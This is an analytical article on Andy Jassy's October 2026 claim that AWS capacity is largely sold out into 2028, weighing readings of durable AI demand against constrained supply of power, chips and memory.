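# How analysts and investors read Andy Jassy's October 2026 claim that AWS is sold out

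## What Jassy said and what "sold out" covers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) is the part of Amazon that rents out computing, storage and AI services. On Friday 23 October 2026, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that AWS had sold its large blocks of computing capacity for 2026, most of those for 2027 and some of those for 2028. He was speaking on a podcast from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, to its co-founder Ben Horowitz and general partner Erik Torenberg. Amazon was due to report its third-quarter results on 29 October.

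Analysts and investors cared about the claim because the big cloud companies have committed more than $800 billion to data centers and AI infrastructure (Fortune, 2026), and nobody can be sure that customers will want all of it. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, and Jassy's hosts asked how he could tell when a build-out had gone too far. In 虎嗅网's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), a Chinese edited version of the 61-minute conversation, Jassy defends the budget by replying that even this sum leaves demand unmet, and he gives the sold-out years as evidence.

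### The wording, year by year

The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* has the closest English record of his words. He said 2026 is "obviously at this point sold out", which is the least surprising part because only ten weeks of the year remained. He also said 2027 is "largely sold out" and "a good chunk" of 2028 is gone. He gave no percentages, so "largely" could mean 70% or 95%, and "a good chunk" could mean a fifth of the year's capacity or half of it.

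Between his remarks about 2027 and 2028, Jassy made an exception. He said AWS always keeps back "a certain amount" for on-demand use and has largely sold "all the big chunks". The big chunks are committed capacity, which is computing that a customer contracts for in advance, often in large blocks and for several years. On-demand capacity is computing that a customer rents as needed, without a long contract. Jassy named two services that draw on the capacity AWS keeps back: EC2, which rents out servers, and Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models made by several companies. Bedrock is mainly a service for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests.

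It isn't quite clear which years the exception covers. In The Information's wording, it comes right after 2027. The Chinese transcript that 叶 published in *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，增速是AWS初期的数百倍，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* begins with a short clip in which the exception comes before all three years. Given that order and the word "always", the natural reading is that AWS holds something back every year, including 2026.

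On-demand customers may still find capacity scarce even though AWS holds some back for them. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) mentions practitioners who had trouble getting even ordinary EC2 servers on demand and ran into similar limits at other cloud providers.

Amazon also partly chooses how much AWS capacity it sells in large blocks, and with different priorities it could have sold out sooner, to fewer buyers. In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, which Amazon excerpted on its website, Jassy wrote that two large customers had asked to buy all of the 2026 capacity running on Graviton, Amazon's own general-purpose processor. Amazon refused because other customers needed it. On the podcast, Jassy said that AI labs, the companies that train leading AI models, will pay almost anything for power and chips, but that AWS would not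 take capacity away from long-standing customers to sell it to them.

### What the headlines lost

Collins (2026) posted a Reuters report for the Texas station KSEV under the headline *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says*. The report includes "largely" in its first sentence and quotes the exception further down, but the headline omits both. Someone who read only the headline might conclude that a small firm can't rent a server from AWS until 2028, or that AWS has nothing left to sell for 2027 if prices rise. Neither follows from what Jassy said. The headline also leaves out his remarks about 2028, which went furthest beyond what he had said before.

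Other outlets shortened the statement differently. EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026) has the most careful headline about what AWS sold, though it covers only the first of the three years. *远期需求旺盛！亚马逊AWS今明年产能都已被抢空，连2028年的算力都快没了*, a second article by the same Chinese journalist, 叶, is at the other extreme. Its headline says that even the computing power for 2028 is nearly gone, which is a stronger claim than "a good chunk" supports.

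*아마존 "AI 클라우드 용량, 2027년까지 사실상 매진"* (정, 2026), a Korean report, made a subtler change and described the sold-out capacity as AI cloud capacity. Jassy's sentence had no such limit. The difference matters because about 85% of AWS revenue comes from services Amazon doesn't count as AI. In July, Amazon put its AI business at a little over $25 billion of annual revenue, against $169 billion for AWS as a whole. The conversation was about AI, and AI buyers probably account for most of the large blocks, but Jassy didn't say so in that passage.

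### Selling capacity that does not exist yet

Jassy used "sold out" to describe contracts relative to planned supply, not whether every machine was running at full capacity.

AWS has to commit money to a data center about two years before it can install servers there, as EconoTimes reported from the podcast. It can order the servers and networking equipment much later, often only a few months ahead. Customers sign in the meantime. Suppose AWS plans ten units of capacity for 2027 and keeps two of them for on-demand use. Once customers have signed for the other eight, AWS has sold all its big chunks for the year, even if it has so far built only five units. (The numbers are invented.)

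In his April letter, Jassy wrote that AWS expected to double its total power capacity by the end of 2027, so much of the capacity it had sold for that year was probably still under construction in October 2026. Customers had already reserved a large share of Trainium4, a version of Amazon's own AI chip that was then about 18 months from general availability.

If construction slips, AWS will owe customers capacity it doesn't have, and "sold out" will then describe a delivery problem. If demand weakens, Amazon can cut back somewhat by not buying servers for buildings it doesn't need to fill, as Jassy said on the podcast. Construction is harder to reverse. By his two-year rule, the data centers that will house AWS's servers in 2027 and for most of 2028 were already under way when he spoke, so AWS could not have added much space for those years, regardless of demand.

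Jassy's wording leaves unclear whether he meant a good chunk of all the capacity AWS will be running in 2028 or only of the capacity it will add that year. *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Jassy said on Amazon's July earnings call that customers usually contract for AI capacity for at least five years. A customer who takes servers in 2026 on those terms still has them in 2028 without signing anything new. If he meant all capacity, the claim therefore follows almost automatically from earlier sales, whereas a claim about added capacity would be a much stronger one about future demand.

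### The financial terms

Most of the argument over the statement involves a few accounting terms. Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers, chips and networking equipment. Amazon's capital expenditure was $53.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That figure covers the whole company, including warehouses, although most of the technology spending supports AWS.

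Free cash flow is cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment. It can turn negative at a profitable company that is building quickly, because the company pays for a building at once but spreads the cost over decades in its profit figures. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $7.6 billion over the twelve months to the end of June, down from $18.2 billion a year earlier, and Fortune attributed the fall to a $66.1 billion rise in equipment purchases. Jassy explained in the April letter that AWS typically pays for land, power and machines 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers for using them.

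The run rate is the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four. AWS's second-quarter revenue was $42.2 billion, which gives the $169 billion mentioned above. Because AWS is growing fast, this is more than its revenue in any twelve-month period so far.

The backlog is the value of contracts that customers have signed for services AWS has not yet delivered. Amazon's filings call it unsatisfied or unrecognized performance obligations, and it stood at about $496 billion at the end of June. A backlog this large makes Jassy's claim plausible but cannot confirm it, because it measures dollars rather than capacity, over contracts with an average of 6.4 years left to run. As EconoTimes pointed out, it does not show how much capacity AWS has sold for any given year, and the timing of the revenue depends on how much customers use and how quickly AWS delivers.

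### Earlier versions of the claim

Jassy had been making versions of this argument since the spring. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, cited a Puget Sound Business Journal report that his April letter was meant to calm shareholders nervous about the scale and timing of the spending. Amazon then planned to spend about $200 billion that year, and Jassy wrote that it was not investing the money "on a hunch". He said AWS already had customer commitments for "a substantial portion" of its 2026 capital expenditure, much of which would start to earn money in 2027 and 2028. He named one customer, OpenAI, which had committed over $100 billion, and mentioned other agreements that Amazon had not announced. He compared commitments with spending, but did not say how much of any particular year's capacity was sold.

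Amazon had just raised its spending plan to $220 billion because memory chips had become more expensive. On the 30 July earnings call, Jassy said the company would still lack the capacity to meet all its 2026 demand, and that he believed the same would be true in 2027. He said demand for 2028 was already "striking", according to Millward.

In July, Jassy compared demand with supply, and demand can include interested customers who have signed nothing. In October, he used the word "sold" and discussed each of the three years separately. He had previously described demand for 2028 as striking, but now said a good chunk of that year was sold. He also said that Amazon "could invest a lot more" without wasting the money.

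Jassy's October statement is firmer than his July one, but an outsider can't tell whether AWS's position had changed a lot in those twelve weeks or he was just putting it more bluntly. He did not say how much AWS had sold since July, and some of the commitments he described in April must already have covered 2027 and 2028. A podcast is also less formal than an earnings call, so his choice of verb may not mean much.

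Jassy did not say how much capacity AWS had sold for the years he called sold, at what prices, or to which customers, so "sold out" could describe capacity sold at high or low prices. In the same interview, he compared AI demand to a barbell. At one end are the AI labs, which he said use more computing than he has ever seen anyone use, and at the other are ordinary companies that use AI to cut costs, for instance in customer service. He did not say how the sold capacity divides between the two ends. The split matters because a contract with a lab that must keep raising money to honor it carries more risk than a contract with a profitable bank.

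### Four readings

Few analysts have commented on the podcast itself. Much of what they have said concerns the July call, the 29 October results or AI spending in general, but their views fall into four broad readings of a claim like Jassy's. Some take it as evidence of durable demand, arguing that customers do not sign for years of computing in advance unless they expect to use it. Others see a sign of short supply, since a company that cannot get enough power, chips or buildings will sell out even if demand is only moderately strong. In the argument over an AI bubble, one side cites full order books as proof that real customers are behind the spending, while the other suspects that too many of those customers depend on money from their own suppliers. Some investors accept that the capacity is sold but doubt that it will earn back what Amazon is spending to build it.

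## The claim as evidence of durable AI demand

The case for durable demand starts with customers signing multi-year contracts before AWS has bought the servers. On this reading, Amazon mostly doesn't have to guess how much customers will want, as it would if it built first and looked for buyers later.

In the podcast, which 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元* (2026) transcribes in Chinese, Jassy admits that when AWS began, Amazon was to some extent building and hoping that customers would come. Amazon knew that its own product teams were spending 70% to 80% of their time on infrastructure, and other companies plausibly had the same trouble, but signed contracts are much better evidence of demand.

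Randall Hunt, chief technology officer of Caylent, a firm that helps companies use AWS, made this argument in August after Amazon's July results, in which the company raised its spending plan while its free cash flow was negative. In *AWS $169B Run Rate, ‘Favorable’ $220B Investment And AI Enterprise Vision*, Haranas (2026) quotes him describing Amazon as "a company funding demand it already has rather than rationing it".

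Quartz (2026) summed up Jassy's April letter as defending the spending on two grounds, customer commitments and a once-in-a-generation technology shift. He repeated both arguments on the podcast. A sold-out 2027 is much better evidence for the commitments, which customers have already signed, than for the shift, which is a belief about what they will want later.

### Jassy's barbell

On the podcast, Jassy compared AWS's early growth with that of its AI business. AWS reached a run rate of about $60 million in its first three years, which the people running it thought was fast. Its AI business passed $25 billion in the first three years of the generative AI boom, more than 400 times as much.

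The comparison somewhat favors AI, because AWS started with no customers, whereas by 2023 it could sell AI to companies that already kept their data and software on AWS. The recent trend is more informative. Jassy put the AI run rate at over $15 billion in his April letter, according to Hoodline, and Amazon put it at just over $25 billion in July, an increase of about two-thirds in a few months.

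The run rate, unlike "sold out", describes services that AWS has already delivered. It is based on the little over $6 billion that AWS earned from AI between April and June 2026. That is solid evidence of demand in 2026, but only indirect evidence of demand in 2029.

Jassy then described AI demand as a barbell. In the version that 虎嗅网 published, the AI labs and a few hugely popular applications are at one end. Companies at the other end use AI for fairly contained jobs that save money, such as catching fraud or handling routine business processes.

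The middle is the software that businesses already run on every day, such as an insurer's claims system or an airline's booking system. Most of these programs use little or no inference yet, but Jassy thinks they will eventually be the largest part of the market. He expects the change to take five to seven years.

The published translations differ on how many applications Jassy meant. In 叶's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元*, he predicts that nearly all existing business applications will use inference heavily by then. In 虎嗅网's edited text, he expects a considerable number, if not most, to do so.

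If the two ends of the barbell have almost sold out AWS by themselves, demand should be far higher once the middle arrives. This argument is reassuring for anyone who worries about AWS's dependence on the labs, because AWS could replace some of its lab business with insurers and airlines in the 2030s. But it also means that most of the customers who are expected to make the demand last have not signed yet.

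### The tenfold price cut

Jassy made this forecast conditional on cheaper inference. He said inference costs have already come down a good deal, but inference is still "an order of magnitude too expensive", so it has to become about ten times cheaper before the middle of the barbell fills out.

His reasoning is about the cost of adding AI to existing business programs, which run on ordinary processors. A company has to rewrite parts of a program to use AI accelerators, the specialized chips that run models, and then pay for inference every time the program calls a model. A customer service bot can justify that cost because each conversation saves some of an employee's paid time. A program that checks millions of small transactions a day earns much less per use, so at the same price the company may never start the rewrite. 虎嗅网's text also mentions a lack of skills and organizational ability,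 which cheaper chips won't fix.

A tenfold cut is demanding but not outlandish. Achieving it within the same five to seven years would require the cost to fall by 28% to 37% a year, or roughly by half every eighteen months to two years. Amazon's own chips can't deliver all of that. Jassy said that Trainium gives 30% to 40% more performance for the money than comparable hardware, and Amazon would have to achieve a gain of that size seven to nine times over to cut the cost tenfold. Smaller models and better software would have to provide much of the remaining reduction.

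Cheaper inference can also be a risk for a company that sells it. If the price falls to a tenth, customers must buy ten times as much to keep AWS's revenue the same. Similarly, if each server can answer ten times as many requests, the same data center can handle ten times as many. Demand for capacity grows only if use rises faster than costs fall.

In the long run, Jassy forecasts that inference will become about ten times cheaper and that businesses will respond by using more than ten times as much of it. This has often happened in computing, and it may well happen here, but nobody has signed a contract for it, and the sold-out years are not direct evidence for either part of the forecast.

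### What customers were using by late October

Six days after the podcast, on the 29 October earnings call, Jassy gave figures closer to actual use. Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, reports that the number of tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that Bedrock handled had grown nearly 17-fold in a year. Over the same period, the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, increased their spending on Bedrock nearly sevenfold.

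The token count measures how much work the models do, not how much customers pay or whether they find the answers useful. It can also rise without any new customers or tasks, because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning, and agents (AI programs that carry out tasks in many steps) reread the same material repeatedly. AWS had also recently added OpenAI's models to Bedrock, and Jassy said their use was growing fast. Some of those customers may have moved from another cloud provider, which would increase demand for AWS but not for AI overall.

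The spending figure is better evidence of durable demand, since large companies don't usually increase their spending sevenfold on something they have no use for. It is also the closest thing to a sign that demand in the middle of the barbell is starting to grow. But Jassy gave no starting amount. He called Bedrock a multibillion-dollar service, which sets a rough minimum for its total revenue, but spending that grew sevenfold from a small base can still be small compared with what the labs spend.

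Together, the two figures may mean that token prices are falling. If all Bedrock customers had increased their spending at the same rate as the Fortune 500, the average price of a token would have dropped by nearly 60% in a year. That is faster than Jassy's condition requires, and total spending would still have grown, as his forecast requires. This evidence is weak because the token figure covers all customers, while the spending figure covers only the Fortune 500. Customers may also have switched to cheaper models, which isn't the same as getting the same work done for less.

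More basically, the Bedrock figures don't show how heavily the buyers of large blocks of AWS capacity will use their machines, which limits the figures as evidence for the sold-out claim. Bedrock draws on the capacity that AWS holds back, so its growth mostly reflects demand from other customers.

Speaking about AWS's AI capacity more widely, Jassy also said on the call that AWS installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, or roughly 6,200 a day, and that customers are "gobbling it up" almost as fast. So AWS doesn't seem to have many new machines waiting for customers. Outsiders can't see whether customers then keep the machines busy, though AWS presumably can.

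He also said that inference brings in "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, which on the July run rate would be more than $12.5 billion a year. The share matters because inference continues for as long as people use a product, whereas training comes in projects, and after each one a lab decides whether to pay for a bigger model. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, by 鲍, includes an AI-assisted Chinese translation in which Jassy adds that the share is still rising. A rising share makes the revenue look more durable, though he did not separate businesses' own inference from the inference that labs buy to serve their users. He also said customers were still at a very early stage in using inference at scale.

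The most telling detail may be 鲍's report that AWS was selling short-term capacity on its previous generation of Trainium chips for more than it had charged in the first half of the year. Old chips normally lose value when new ones appear. Customers who rent older chips for a short time presumably have work for them now and aren't betting on demand in 2028. The higher price could reflect a shortage as much as strong demand, but it counts against the idea that customers are mainly signing contracts for machines they don't need.

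The figures for agents are harder to interpret. Jassy said tens of thousands of customers were using AgentCore, a Bedrock service for building and running agents, and that they had deployed twice as many agents in the third quarter as in the previous three quarters combined. That is six times the average for those three quarters. Many of these agents could be experiments that customers will abandon, and a deployed agent may do a lot of work or hardly any.

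### Felton and the outside voices

John Felton, AWS's chief financial officer, told the news site Axios that he was comfortable with the spending. According to EconoTimes, he pointed to the backlog and to demand from large AI labs, other large companies and smaller businesses.

Felton was probably speaking before the podcast. DoNews' *AWS CFO：AI基础设施投入可持续，投资回报周期不足三年* (2026), a machine-written news brief, dates very similar remarks to 16 October, a week before Jassy's. In that account, Felton called the spending sustainable because it was driving real innovation, and said that AI servers pay for themselves in less than three years. He also argued that people should think of AI as a way to become more productive, not only to cut costs.

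That last point affects how long the demand can last. A company that uses AI only to make its call center cheaper can't save more than the call center costs, while one that uses it to make new products has no such limit. Felton describes something closer to the middle of Jassy's barbell and says it is already under way, whereas Jassy put most of it years in the future.

Felton's list of customers also includes more than the labs, which helps the case that demand will last. But he didn't say how much each group had committed, and Amazon's filing doesn't divide the backlog by customer, so smaller businesses could account for a quarter of it or almost none.

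Most of the outsiders who drew this conclusion from the podcast itself were financial journalists. 叶 saw Jassy's statement as a sign that businesses were still strongly willing to invest in cloud and AI infrastructure. That goes a bit beyond what Jassy said, because he did not identify the buyers, and a few labs could have taken most of the large blocks of capacity. 叶 also thought Amazon had some protection if businesses became less willing to invest, because it can stop ordering servers. This reasoning is sound as far as servers go.

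Others largely accepted the claim. *Amazon* (2026), an article in the German traders' daily Traderzeitung, presented it as evidence against fears of an AI bubble. Bishop (2026) wrote in *Amazon earnings preview*, the day before the results, that demand for AWS exceeded supply and that investors were now looking for signals about Amazon's spending in 2027. Neither had independent evidence about what customers would do with the capacity. Bank analysts and fund managers have commented more on Amazon's results than on the podcast.

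Most people who make the case in detail also gain if others believe it. Jassy and Felton have to defend a very large budget to shareholders, and Hunt's firm makes its money from AWS customers. The podcast's hosts have an interest too, since Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in AI companies. The web page for an earlier episode, a16z's *The State of AI with Marc & Ben* (2024), lists the Jassy interview alongside an announcement Horowitz co-wrote about an investment in TypeSafe AI. In its notes for another episode, which VoiceRank reposted, the firm warns that it may hold investments in the companies discussed.

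The hosts did raise the worry that the world doesn't have enough money to finance all this building, as well as investors' nervousness about CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. An interest in the answer doesn't make Amazon's figures wrong. A chief executive who misstates past usage on an earnings call risks legal trouble, so the Bedrock growth rates deserve more trust than the same speaker's prediction about the 2030s.

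### From a contract to lasting use

A contract for 2028 is good evidence that a customer was willing to commit in 2026. But even if Amazon isn't guessing about 2028, the customer is relying on its own forecast, which could be wrong. Suppose an AI lab expects its business to triple by 2028 and books computing capacity to match, but the business only doubles. AWS still has the contract, but the lab has more capacity than it needs and will sign for less next time.

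Customers may also have reasons to book more than they expect to use. For a lab, running out of computing can mean turning customers away or falling behind a rival, which could easily cost more than some idle servers. Amazon says that revenue timing depends partly on usage, which suggests that some customers can use up their commitments at their own pace. If so, weak use would reduce AWS's revenue before any contract ended.

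People who take the claim as proof of demand have a fairly good reply when it comes to servers. Hunt said that servers and networking equipment break even in under three years and last five to six, which is close to what Felton and Jassy have said. With a five-year contract, AWS would recover the cost of a server about two years before the customer could leave, and the server would be near the end of its life when the contract ended. If those figures are right and the customer pays, AWS can profit on the server even if demand doesn't outlast the contract.

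Their other reply is that customers who put AI next to their data tend to stay. Matt Wood, who leads AI at AWS, described the pattern in September in *AWS’ $220B AI Plan Is Driving A Sales Flywheel Effect* (Haranas, 2026). He said that as customers use more AI, they use more of AWS's ordinary services, which produce more data and applications, which lead to more use of AI.

Golf's PGA Tour is a small example. Fortune (2026) reported that the Tour moved its ball-tracking system, media archive, website and app to AWS when it opened a new headquarters about five years ago, and later added AI. Brian Olsavsky, Amazon's chief financial officer, said on the July call that customers who want the full benefits of AI were moving to the cloud faster.

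An organization like that would find leaving AWS a nuisance, so its demand will probably last. But it isn't the kind of customer that reserves a large block of a year's capacity. The big deals Jassy discussed on 29 October were for hundreds of megawatts or even gigawatts (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). A lab buying at that scale may find it easier to move, since it can divide its work among several cloud providers and has a strong incentive to look for the cheapest.

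On the same call, Jassy said Amazon had planned its capital expenditure for the next eight to ten quarters and had visibility into these large deals into 2029. That is a year further than he went on the podcast, though "visibility" is weaker than "sold" and could include deals still under negotiation.

The reply about servers doesn't apply to the buildings. Jassy said a data center lasts about 30 years, so it needs roughly six five-year contracts, and the customers who have bought up AWS's capacity have signed only the first. Five-year contracts that begin between 2026 and 2028 end between 2031 and 2033, almost exactly the years by which Jassy expects ordinary business software to be using inference on a large scale. If that demand comes late and the labs don't renew, AWS will need other tenants for buildings with about 25 years left.

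## The claim as a sign of short supply

People who see durable demand in Jassy's statement focus mostly on the customers. Others take it partly as an admission that Amazon can't get enough power, chips and memory, even with $220 billion to spend.

Most of the material for this reading comes from Jassy himself and goes back more than a year. In August 2025, after a quarter that disappointed investors, he blamed a lack of chips and power and said AWS "could be doing more revenue" if it had more capacity, according to Fudzilla's *AWS hits capacity wall* (2025). In his April 2026 letter he wrote of "capacity constraints that yield unserved demand", a phrase that Miller (2026) highlighted for Dow Jones in *Amazon CEO Says AWS Still Has Capacity Constraints*. A shortage is a convenient explanation for a chief executive, who can present slow growth as a sign of strong demand, so Jassy's account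 is worth checking against evidence that Amazon doesn't control.

### Telling a surge from a shortage

Suppose two cloud companies each plan to add ten units of capacity next year. The first builds all ten, and customers ask for fifteen. The second can only get parts for six, and customers ask for eight. Both companies sell out. But once the missing parts arrive, the second company will have two units that nobody wants, while the first will still have customers waiting.

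Rental prices help to tell these cases apart only when read alongside the amount that providers deliver, because a surge in demand and a shortage of parts both push prices up. If prices rise while providers deliver less, supply has probably shrunk, but if providers are delivering more than ever, demand must be growing faster than supply. Delivery times and waiting lists can then show which part is limiting supply.

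AWS is certainly delivering more. Amazon (2026) reported that AWS revenue grew 39.3% in the year to the third quarter, and AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025. These figures rule out the crudest supply argument, that AWS is sold out because it is hardly building anything. But AWS could still be growing much more slowly than it would if it could get everything it needs.

### Power and buildings

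Buildings and their power supply take longest, about two years. The current plan for them dates from October 2025, when Jassy told analysts that AWS had doubled its power capacity since 2022 and would double it again by the end of 2027. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* reported that he counted power, data centers and chips together as capacity. But he measured it in gigawatts, and *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, noted his emphasis on power. AWS had added more than 3.8 gigawatts in the previous twelve months and expected to add at least one more by the end of 2025.

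The first doubling took about three years, or roughly 26% growth a year. To complete the second in a little over two years, AWS needs to grow its power capacity by about 40% a year. On the July 2026 earnings call, Jassy said AWS was still on track to double its 2025 capacity by the end of 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*. That is encouraging, but well over half of the time for the second doubling still remained.

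According to 鲍, Jassy also forecast on 29 October that AWS's revenue would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. That is close to the rate at which AWS plans to add power, as one would expect if it has already sold nearly everything it can build. The match may be partly a coincidence, since a gigawatt of AI chips earns a different amount from a gigawatt of storage, and prices change.

### AI chips and ordinary processors

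Servers have a short lead time only if the chips for them have already been made. According to the excerpt Amazon published from the April letter, Trainium2 had largely sold out and Trainium3, which had only started shipping at the beginning of 2026, was nearly fully subscribed. Together with the early reservations for Trainium4, this looks much like the October statement about years, because the nearest supply was gone and the furthest was partly taken.

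Amazon designs its own chips, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. But it still relies on other companies to manufacture those chips and the memory that goes with them.

鲍 reports that Amazon intends to sell Trainium, its AI chip, for use outside AWS from the end of 2027. This hints that AI chips may not be the tightest constraint for much longer. If AWS expected to have buildings and power ready but no chips to put in them, it would presumably keep the chips. Selling them makes more sense if other companies have space that AWS lacks, although Amazon may also just want money from customers who would never move to AWS.

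Ordinary processors have also become scarce, which Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis blames on AI agents. In remarks that appear in Wccftech's *Amazon Tripled Its CPU Servers and Still Ran Out*, he said that 100 megawatts of AI chips used to need only one megawatt of ordinary processors, or less. Agents need far more because they run programs and use other software. AI labs also need ordinary processors to train models on such tasks. Patel said Amazon and Microsoft had run out of these processors. He was discussing agents in general, not Jassy's statement.

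Two other details fit his account. A headline from The Information, *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch*, suggests that AWS has been trying to free up processors inside the company. Jassy also said on the October call that the backlog for the previous generation of Graviton had doubled in a quarter, even though a newer version was available. The customers who ordered the older chips probably couldn't wait for better ones.

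### Memory

Memory may be the most awkward constraint, because a shortage affects both AI servers and ordinary ones. In 虎嗅网's version of the podcast, Jassy said high-bandwidth memory and ordinary server memory were both in extremely tight supply, and that allocating the available supply was a test for every cloud provider.

High-bandwidth memory is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside an AI chip so that data can reach it quickly. Ordinary server memory goes into almost every machine that AWS rents out. The same few manufacturers dominate both markets, and high-bandwidth memory uses more factory capacity per gigabyte. When manufacturers make more of it for AI chips, they have less capacity for ordinary memory, so the AI boom can also raise the cost of servers that don't do AI work, such as one that runs an insurer's payroll.

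AWS also has to choose how to divide its money, and any limited allocation it gets from a supplier, between AI servers, which need expensive memory, and ordinary ones. Serving only the AI labs would be simpler, and probably more profitable for a while.

Higher memory prices added $20 billion to Amazon's 2026 budget, but that money mostly pays for the same equipment, so the increase isn't evidence that AWS is building more or that customers want more. Memory prices must have risen by much more than 10% to add 10% to the total, because memory is only part of a server and servers are only part of the budget.

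Prices may keep going up. TrendForce, a market research firm, forecast that contract prices for server memory would rise by 13% to 18% in the third quarter of 2026 and continue rising through the second half of 2027. Akash Network cites the forecast while advising readers to lock in rental rates now. Akash runs a marketplace for computing, so it benefits if they take the advice, but the forecast is TrendForce's and agrees with what suppliers have been saying. ServerNews' *Основные облачные вычислительные мощности Amazon забронированы на весь 2027 год* (2026), a Russian report on Jassy's statement, mentions that makers of memory and of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto chips, also have some product lines booked through 2027 and beyond.

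High prices may not bring more supply quickly, because a memory company that wants to expand has to wait for those machines, just as AWS waits for memory. Jassy said on the podcast that he expected tight supply to last several years.

### When a customer wants an ordinary server

InfoQ found practitioners complaining that they had trouble getting even ordinary EC2 servers on demand. These complaints are some of the little evidence from people who use AWS and were responding to the podcast. They are anecdotal and don't establish how common the problem is, because engineers who have just failed to get a server are more likely to join such a discussion than those who got one quickly. Availability also varies by place and type of server, so one customer can fail to get any while another nearby has no difficulty. Still, the complaints fit Patel's explanation, and a shortage of AI chips alone wouldn't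 account for them.

They are also a little hard to reconcile with Jassy's promise not to take capacity from long-standing customers and sell it to AI labs. As evidence of how AWS treats customers, he recalled that during the pandemic it sent engineers to help them cut their cloud bills, which slowed its own growth.

The promise mainly covers the machines that customers already have. AWS could leave a retailer's 1,000 servers alone and still have nothing to offer when the retailer wants another 200 before Christmas. But in 虎嗅网's edited text, Jassy also says that AWS's job includes helping existing customers expand smoothly. If the practitioners' experience is at all typical, AWS isn't always doing that.

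### What it costs to rent an AI chip

AWS sells short reservations of AI chips called Capacity Blocks, and customers pay the reservation fee up front. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* says the company updates these prices regularly to follow supply and demand. They are therefore a better indicator of short supply than the prices in large contracts, which are private.

AWS raised EC2 Capacity Block prices by 15% in January 2026, and Amazon attributed the increase to supply and demand, according to Techzine's *AWS increases EC2 Capacity Block prices by 15 percent*. Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reports that AWS raised them again by about 20% from 1 July. The two increases compound to about 38%.

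The rise may have grown since then. *亚马逊已成英伟达“打工仔”？* (2026), a note on Amazon's results by the Chinese investment research firm Dolphin Research, cites press reports of four consecutive quarterly increases in 2026, totaling 50% to 70%. That count is hard to reconcile with Converge Digest, which lists July's increase as the second of the year. The total is more plausible, because AWS had scheduled another update for October, and an increase of 9% to 23% would have brought the total into that range.

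These increases aren't limited to AWS. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the prices that 75 providers post for 17 models of graphics processor (GPU), the most common type of AI chip. The median hourly on-demand prices were as follows.

| Chips | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Released in 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| Released from 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
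| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 |

The top row exaggerates the change. The group includes Nvidia's B300, a powerful and expensive chip that nobody could rent in October 2024, so part of the rise comes from the addition of better chips. The middle row is more informative, because chips that are at least three years old would normally get cheaper, and these became about 19% more expensive. The oldest chips became 40% cheaper. So the shortage seems to cover recent chips, and customers don't seem desperate enough to bid up every chip that can run a model.

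Prices for individual chips rose particularly fast in the spring of 2026. By April, rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 40%, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. The firm attributed the increase to a jump in demand. It cited the growing use of open models, AI labs spending newly raised money on chips, and the growth of Anthropic's annualized revenue from $9 billion to over $25 billion in a single quarter.

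Around the same time, the investor Tomasz Tunguz wrote on his blog that the price of renting Nvidia's newer B200 had more than doubled in six weeks, from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour. He found that every major model release since September 2025 had coincided with or come just before a jump in its price. That would suggest demand caused the jumps, since a model release doesn't reduce the supply of chips. But labs release models so often that almost any price jump would fall close to a release, which weakens this evidence.

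The stronger argument is that providers are installing more AI chips than ever while customers are paying more for them, even for chip models that should be losing value. A parts shortage with only ordinary demand wouldn't raise both prices and deliveries. The parts are short mainly because demand has outgrown a fast-growing supply, so this reading is much closer to the demand reading than it first appears.

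They differ over how long it lasts. When demand surges and the supply chain has two-year delays, prices can stay high well after demand has stopped accelerating. Anxious customers may also sign earlier and longer contracts than they otherwise would.

### Less new revenue in the third quarter

If supply is the limit, AWS's growth should depend on when new capacity comes online. A possible example came in October. Dolphin Research noticed that AWS's quarterly revenue rose by $3.75 billion between the second and third quarters, compared with $4.65 billion between the first and second. The increase was about a fifth smaller, even though Jassy was calling AWS sold out.

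Management's explanation was that capacity arrives unevenly from quarter to quarter. This is plausible, because a data center can't bring in revenue until it opens. If several large ones open in May, the second quarter will look strong and the third may look flat by comparison. Dolphin accepted the broad idea and concluded that AWS's problem was the pace of supply and investors' very high expectations, rather than demand. But it complained that management hadn't really answered questions about the slowdown.

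The backlog supports the explanation. It grew by $82 billion during the quarter, to $578 billion, so customers were signing contracts much faster than AWS was turning them into revenue. If demand had weakened, new contracts would probably have slowed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a few very large contracts can raise the backlog while other customers are cutting back.

The second quarter was also unusual. Millward reported in July that its revenue increase was 80% larger than the previous record, which must therefore have been about $2.6 billion. The third quarter's increase of $3.75 billion was still the second-largest in AWS's history. Revenue grew by 8.9% in that quarter, an annual rate of about 41%, which is close to the growth that Jassy forecasts for 2027 and 2028.

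The supply limit has not stopped AWS's growth from accelerating. Fortune reported that its annual growth rate rose from 20% in the third quarter of 2025 to 37% by the second quarter of 2026. AWS seems to keep raising the limit, in uneven steps.

### Customers who won't wait

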